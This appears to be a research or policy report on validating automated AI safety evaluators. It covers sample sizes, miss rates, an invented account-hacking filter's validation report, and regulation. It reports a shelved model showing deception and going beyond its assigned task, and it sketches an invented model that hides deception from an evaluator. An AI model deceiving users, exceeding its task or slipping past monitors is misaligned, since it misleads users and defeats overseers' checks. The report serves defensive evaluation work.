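| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 |

A small test can make an evaluator look more accurate than it is. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that a check with extra rules caught all seven non-compliant answers in a set of 54. With only seven such answers, the true miss rate could still be 35%. The prompt for the paper's main judge included the expected behaviour for each item, but on most kinds of label the judge agreed with the author only about as often as a judge that always gives the most common answer.

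The team must choose the sample size before it sees any results. Suppose it tests 59 items and, if it finds one miss, adds 34 more to reach the 93 in the table. An evaluator with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would then pass 7.5% of the time, not 5%.

The smallest test also rejects too many good evaluators. An evaluator that truly misses 2% of harmful items would have only a 30% chance of a perfect score on 59 items. With 311 items and up to nine misses allowed, it would pass about 90% of the time, with no higher risk of accepting an evaluator that misses 5%.

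These calculations assume that the items are independent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) warns that the 3,975 rows in its validation file are not, because they cover only 3,496 different responses. Rewording items causes the same problem but is harder to notice. If a team makes 300 items by writing 30 harmful answers in ten ways each, and errors on versions of the same answer have a correlation of 0.5, the test gives only as much information as about 55 independent items.

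A team can test a filter on many safe items without having people read them all, which would take 88 hours for 10,511 answers at thirty seconds each. If only one answer in 10,000 is harmful, practically all of a random sample of traffic is safe. The team can run the filter on the whole sample and have people read only the flagged answers, mixed with some passed ones so that the readers can't tell which is which. To measure how many harmful answers the filter misses, the team still needs labelled harmful items.

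A judge that favours one model's style will do so however many questions the benchmark contains. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calculates how reliably judged benchmarks tell models apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two judges with 30 questions reached 0.75, as did one judge with 77. No number of questions could get a single judge above a certain level, which depends on the judges and the rubric.

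Graded scores may also need repeated runs. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a score on a 100-point scale became much more stable as the number of runs rose from one to five. With ten runs, it was stable to within about a point.

### Limits for severe harm

An average miss rate can hide the worst mistakes, so *When No Benchmark Exists* separately counts critical misses, which are cases of critical or high severity that a judge rates as low severity or passes. The two smallest of its five judges made too many critical misses for real use. The paper used the largest judge's ratings as the reference instead of human ratings, so this result shows only that the two smallest judges disagreed badly with the largest one.

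MagicSchool keeps a pool of severe failures that its evaluators should always flag. Such a pool helps guard against making evaluators too lenient, which is tempting when most flags are false alarms. But if a team uses the pool to adjust prompts, it becomes tuning data, so the protocol needs a separate pool for validation.

### A worked example: a live filter

This case and its numbers are invented. A company's chatbot handles a million exchanges a day. The company expects about 100 of them to contain usable help with breaking into other people's accounts, and wants a judge to block these answers automatically.

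The company sets the limit on misses at 5%, which would let at most five harmful answers through on an average day. It limits false alarms on ordinary traffic to 0.1%, or about 1,000 a day, because its support team can handle that many complaints. For harmless answers about account security, which are much rarer, it accepts up to 5%. The validation report fits on one page:

| Validation report | Invented example |
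|---|---|
| Evaluator | Judge model 2.1 with rubric 1.4, temperature 0; an unreadable verdict blocks the answer |
| Purpose | Block harmful answers before users see them, without human review |
| Measurand | Usable help with breaking into another person's account |
| Scope | English and Spanish answers of up to 4,000 words from chatbot version 5 |
| Reference standard | Two security specialists who don't see the verdicts; a third settles disagreements |
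| Protocol | Locked on 2 March; testing began on 9 March with items new to the developers |

| Test | Limit | Errors allowed | Errors found | Upper 95% bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, English, up to 2,000 words | 5% | 9 of 311 | 4 | 2.9% | Pass |
| Misses, Spanish, up to 2,000 words | 5% | 9 of 311 | 7 | 4.2% | Pass |
| Misses, 2,000 to 4,000 words | 5% | 9 of 311 | 31 | 13% | Fail |
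| Misses, answers with six of eight steps | 5% | 5 of 208 | 3 | 3.7% | Pass |
| Misses, harmful answers that open with an apology | 5% | 5 of 208 | 1 | 2.3% | Pass |
| False alarms, ordinary traffic | 0.1% | 5 of 10,511 | 3 | 0.07% | Pass |
| False alarms, harmless advice on account security | 5% | 5 of 208 | 4 | 4.3% | Pass |
| Verdicts that change on another day | 1% | 5 of 1,049 | 2 | 0.6% | Pass |
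| Verdicts that change on the backup host | 1% | 5 of 1,049 | 3 | 0.7% | Pass |
| Requests on which an attacker beats the filter within 200 attempts | 10% | 5 of 103 | 4 | 8.7% | Pass |

| Decision | |
|---|---|
| Released for | Answers of up to 2,000 words |
| Not released for | Longer answers |
| Revalidate after | A new judge model, rubric, policy or chatbot version; a suspected leak of test items; a stop on the control chart |

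If every answer were short enough, the filter would block about 98 of the 100 harmful answers a day, along with about 285 harmless ones. Only about one in four blocked answers would be harmful, a proportion the company accepted when it chose its limits.

The filter missed 10% of harmful long answers, far above the limit. The company can't raise the limit now or average the long answers with the short ones. The simplest response is to stop the chatbot from writing more than 2,000 words until the company has a filter that works on longer answers.

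Alternatively, the developers could cut long answers into overlapping pieces and run the filter on each. An evaluator that works on pieces needs its own validation, so the company has to repeat the tests on long answers, including the tests for false alarms. It needs 311 new harmful answers, because the developers will have studied the old ones to find out what went wrong.

The company should report the failed attempt even if the next one succeeds. An evaluator that is just too weak has about a 5% chance of passing each attempt by luck, so it would have about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

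People could also handle some of the difficult cases. Clegg and colleagues suggest sending critical verdicts to a person when evaluators disagree. The company could do this for long answers, but users would have to wait, and the reviewers would never see an answer that all the evaluators wrongly passed.

### How published proposals compare

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) comes closest to this protocol. It recommends checking a judge against human labels on a representative sample, setting the acceptable level of agreement in advance, and repeating the check whenever the provider updates the model. It also advises against letting a judge make the final decision when the stakes are high. It gives a correlation above 0.7 as an example of an acceptable level, but correlation is weak evidence of accuracy, as explained earlier.

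*MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on medical chatbots, used 300 expert-labelled items to choose its judge, with half held back to check the choice. The judge had to give readable output more than 99% of the time. The researchers also gave priority to catching severe harm but stated no minimum for it, so their procedure can't show that the best candidate it finds is good enough.

Other proposals rely on disclosure. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) proposes treating a judge's result as reliable only if the report states which items the judge assessed, how small changes affected its verdicts, how strongly repeated verdicts were correlated and how the researchers made their decisions. *LLJ Cards* also calls for documentation without setting a pass mark. The minimum protocol by Norman and colleagues sets a numerical limit for position bias but not for accuracy.

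### Fixed pass marks or full disclosure?

A universal pass mark is hard to justify, because the acceptable miss rate depends on how a team uses the evaluator, and a single number can also depend on things other than the evaluator's quality. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a result passes one check if three judges have an average pairwise kappa of at least 0.6 on 200 items. In one comparison, two large general-purpose judges had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, but only 0.24 and 0.28 with Llama Guard. The average was 0.44, which fails, although the two large judges alone would have passed. The paper treats the check as a measure of consistency and leaves errors that the judges share to a separate validation.

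Disclosure avoids these problems, because readers can apply whatever limit suits them. But it works only if they can interpret the results and can refuse to use the evaluator. Chatbot users can usually do neither, and a developer could disclose a miss rate of 30% and keep using the evaluator.

Drug testing relies on disclosure to a regulator, who can reject the limits a company chooses even though FDA's *Q2(R2) Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2024), the American edition of the ICH guideline, isn't legally binding. Food testing has a fixed pass mark, the 5% limit on misses. This is possible because the law already sets how much of each drug is acceptable in food, and a residue is equally harmful whichever laboratory tests for it.

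Most safety evaluators are in the same position as drug tests, except that often no regulator oversees them. Each team should therefore set its own limits, explain them before testing and publish the full results. Shared limits make sense for a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, where the damage is the same whichever chatbot gave the answer. A government would first have to define what counts as help, as food law defines how much residue is acceptable.

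For every kind of evaluator, limits on error rates should apply to the upper confidence bound rather than the observed rate, because a filter that misses 5 of 100 harmful answers could have a true miss rate of 10%. Teams should publish the counts and the method but keep the test items private, and let an outside auditor inspect the items.

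## What would adopting such a protocol change?

A developer that adopted the protocol would have to revise its published figures before changing its models. It would also have to drop some of its claims about which model is safer, and some of its release decisions would change.

### Published figures

The table uses the evaluator from the running example, which catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. In the first two rows, the evaluator scores 10,000 outputs from each model and people label 500 of them. In the last row, people read every flagged output.

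| Finding | Without the protocol | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's failure rate | 2.9% | 1.0%, give or take 0.75 points |
| Model B compared with model A | B is worse, at 3.8% against 2.9% | B's rate is 1.0 point higher, give or take 1.2 points |
| No failures in 1,000 outputs | None found | None found, with a detection limit of 0.33% |

Correction lowers Model A's reported failure rate from 2.9% to 1.0% without any change in the model. Readers comparing the new figure with last year's could easily mistake this for progress, so a developer should publish both raw and corrected rates for at least one release. Correction can also raise a rate. If the harm were subtle and the evaluator caught only 20% of it, a true failure rate of 20% would appear as 5.6% before correction.

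### Comparisons between models

The raw difference between the two models is 0.88 points, with a margin of about 0.5. This difference is conclusive only if the evaluator makes the same errors on both models, and Fiedler's results show that it may not. Measuring the errors separately for each model widens the margin to 1.2 points, so the difference is no longer conclusive. With 1,000 labels per model instead of 500, the margin would be about 0.9 points, just small enough to separate them.

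Reading all 664 flagged outputs would take less time, about five and a half hours at thirty seconds each. Reviewers would confirm about 90 failures for model A and 180 for model B. The two models could have the same number of actual failures only if the evaluator caught about twice as large a share of B's as of A's.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds biological risk evaluations hard to compare between companies because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Validating each company's evaluator wouldn't remove these differences, but readers would know which gaps between companies' results are larger than the evaluators' errors.

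### Release decisions

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company saw high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

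"Didn't quite" suggests a narrow miss, and an evaluator's errors matter most when a result is close to the limit. Suppose a company releases a model only if it deceives users in fewer than 1% of test conversations. It corrects its results with error rates that it measured on an older model, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. These two invented models would both mislead it:

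| New model | True rate of deception | Evaluator's real error rates on this model | Corrected rate | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, but with a style that sets off false alarms | 0.8% | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 3% | 1.9% | Shelve |
| Good at hiding deception | 2.0% | Catches 40%, wrongly flags 2% | 0.9% | Release |

Both decisions are wrong, but releasing the second model is more dangerous. The protocol guards against both by requiring new measurements of error rates whenever the tested model changes.

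Adopting the protocol would also make some results inconclusive. With 500 labels, a corrected rate of 0.8% has a margin of about 0.7 points, so the true rate could be on either side of the 1% limit. A company that must show its model is below the limit would have to delay the release and collect more labels, while one that stops only when a model is shown to be above the limit would go ahead. The protocol requires the first rule, because the upper confidence bound must be below the limit.

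Fixing the criteria in advance also matters after a bad result. A company that has failed its own test has a strong reason to look for faults in the evaluator, and much less reason after a pass. If it has already validated the evaluator and published the evaluator's limits, outsiders can tell whether a complaint points to a new fault or is merely convenient.

### What validation would cost

The hypothetical account-hacking filter in the previous section gives a rough idea of the work involved. Its tests need 1,349 harmful answers and 208 harmless ones about account security, plus ordinary traffic. The estimate below assumes that specialists take ten minutes to write or collect each of these answers with a model's help, and that two people then label it. It also assumes that reading takes three minutes for a shorter answer and twelve for one of 2,000 to 4,000 words.

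| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Preparing 1,557 answers | 260 |
| Labelling 1,246 shorter answers twice | 125 |
| Labelling 311 long answers twice | 124 |
| Third opinions on one answer in ten | 12 |
| Checking 100 answers from ordinary traffic twice | 10 |
| Total | 531 |

At an assumed $100 an hour, this comes to about $53,000, an eighth of what METR spent on AI analysis of a single incident. It would be about $27,000 at $50 an hour and $80,000 at $150. Computing would add less than $400 if each verdict cost one cent, since the tests need fewer than 40,000 verdicts.

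The long answers make up a fifth of the set but take half the labelling time, so the thirty seconds per item used elsewhere in this report would be far too little for them. A validation set of agent transcripts could take many times longer to label.

A wider scope also costs more. The filter in the earlier example, with 20 combinations of harm and language, would need 6,220 harmful answers, or 311 for each combination. At the same speeds, preparing and labelling them would take about 1,690 hours, nearly a full working year for one person, and cost $169,000.

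### Would validation be out of date on completion?

AI companies replace models every few months, and a provider can withdraw a judge model at any time. The National Fair Housing Alliance ran into this problem when it tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "endpoint volatility" for the risk that losing the judge model breaks the whole evaluation, and asks for documented plans to replace the judge.

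Most of the money goes into the labelled answers, which can be reused when the judge changes, so the objection is weaker than it seems. A team with a private labelled set can test a replacement judge in an afternoon. The team still needs fresh labels when the model being tested changes, but labelling 500 of the new model's outputs twice, at three minutes per label, would take 50 hours.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. The EU's code for developers of the most advanced models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most model evaluations. The 531 hours of validation would take four people about 17 working days. A developer that started only when the new model was ready would use most of the 20 days on validation, so it should validate the evaluator beforehand and leave only the 50-hour check until the model is ready.

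### Would it favour large companies?

A large developer can easily afford $53,000, but that could be a small auditor's whole budget. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects that outside testers will often be short of resources, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation can count as good practice.

Laboratories deal with this by validating a shared method once and letting each user verify it. The publisher of a classifier could pay for the full study, and a small team would then check it only on its own language and type of text. An organisation with a private labelled set could also run other people's evaluators on it, which would spread the labelling cost and keep the labels secret.

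Lawmakers can also vary the duties by company size. The EU code provides for simpler compliance for smaller companies and lets them ask the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, for support with external evaluations. But smaller companies should not get a more generous limit on errors, because an evaluator that misses 30% of harmful answers is no safer when a small company runs it. They should instead get help with the cost or claim a narrower scope.

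### Would it become a formality?

A company could follow every step of the protocol and still choose generous limits, easy test items and friendly reviewers. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that AI companies already make such choices when they decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. In Martino Lena's view, nobody holds the companies accountable for these decisions or requires companies to disclose them as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that makes the choices visible without dictating them.

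This is slightly overstated for companies that have signed the EU code. They agree to record the key decisions in their risk assessments and to justify certain choices of method if the AI Office asks. But the public doesn't see those records, and a regulator has to know what to ask for.

Publishing the limits, the reasons for them and the raw counts would make a weak validation easier to spot. Somebody also has to look at the material itself. In its housing study, NFHA found through manual audits that automated scoring had missed invented facts and faults in the prompt templates. The study would still have passed a checklist that required only that the scoring be run.

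### Did regulation improve medical laboratories?

In 1988, after newspapers reported that laboratories were misreading smear tests for cervical cancer, Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments. The law extended federal quality rules to nearly every American laboratory that tests patients' samples. Except for certain simple tests, a laboratory must verify the performance of a commercial test before reporting results, and must do more work to establish the performance of a test it has developed or modified. It must also take part in proficiency testing for many common measurements.

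The law's effect on accuracy is hard to establish because many smaller laboratories had no proficiency scores from before it, and no comparable group stayed outside it. Scores may rise because laboratories improve, but also because weak ones stop offering a test or staff take extra care with samples they recognise as proficiency tests. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found too little data to determine how common serious quality problems were. The proficiency results it examined suggested that hospital laboratories might not have improved in the preceding years.

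Studies of voluntary accreditation have a similar problem, because the laboratories that apply may already be better than the rest. The main reason to validate safety evaluators is therefore that validation can expose errors, not that compulsory validation has been proven to make medical tests more accurate.

The three institutes' joint maths test led Singapore to correct its procedure. This is direct evidence that comparing results exposes errors, but it is only one case and had no control group. AI regulators could collect better evidence by introducing a validation requirement in stages and testing all the evaluators on the same hidden outputs before and after each stage.

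### Who could require it?

A rule about evaluators would cover how often the judge was wrong. Most of the candidates below deal mainly with evaluations, where a rule might instead cover how many prompts a developer used.

| Possible source of a requirement | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but one way to comply with a binding law | Indirectly for judges, more directly for filters |
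| NIST's draft guidance | Voluntary | Mainly the evaluation |
| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 | Voluntary unless a customer or regulator demands it | Yes, as the test method |
| Company safety cases | Each company sets its own rules, unless a regulator intervenes | Only if the company includes it |
| US bills | Not law | Depends on rules that a new regulator would write |

Appendix 3 of the EU code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It doesn't mention the error rates of automated judges, but it defines internal validity as results that are "as accurate as scientifically possible" in the test setting, which a developer can hardly claim with an unvalidated judge. The suggested evidence includes large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, checks for spurious correlations, and either blinded annotators or a report of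 how well they agree. The code offers these only as examples and sets no limits on errors. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote the same three qualities.

Live filters get closer attention because they count as safety measures. Developers must test whether such measures work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The tests must include deliberate attacks. These requirements cover much of what the protocol requires of a filter, including revalidation.

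The code also leaves a gap by exempting "lighter-touch" evaluations during a model's life, such as automated ones, from Appendix 3 (*Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the code). A model must still undergo a full assessment before it goes on the market. After that, the lighter tests help determine whether the developer looks more closely, so an evaluator that misses most harm could prevent a fuller assessment from starting.

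The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It could use such requests to ask for an evaluator's error rates, but it has limited capacity to check the answers. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), while the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had asked for 100.

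The AI Office is also developing a system to score external evaluators, the organisations that test models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report from October 2026, covers their qualifications and their independence from the developer. A qualified, independent organisation can still use a poor judge, so the score should also reflect whether the organisation has validated its tools.

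Accreditation would be the most direct way to require validation of the evaluator, because ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate the methods they develop or modify. A safety case could also require it. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a company's argument depends on a filter stopping 95% of harmful answers, the evidence should include the validation report. But the company usually writes the case and decides whether it is convincing, so a regulator or outside auditor would need the right to reject it.

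*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors could ask for validation reports even if no law mentions them. Hashim and colleagues also compare three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval for each advanced model.

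An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, already called for independent audits, with duties that varied by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A licensing law would make evaluator validation more urgent, because a false alarm could then keep a safe model off the market and a miss could give a dangerous one official approval.
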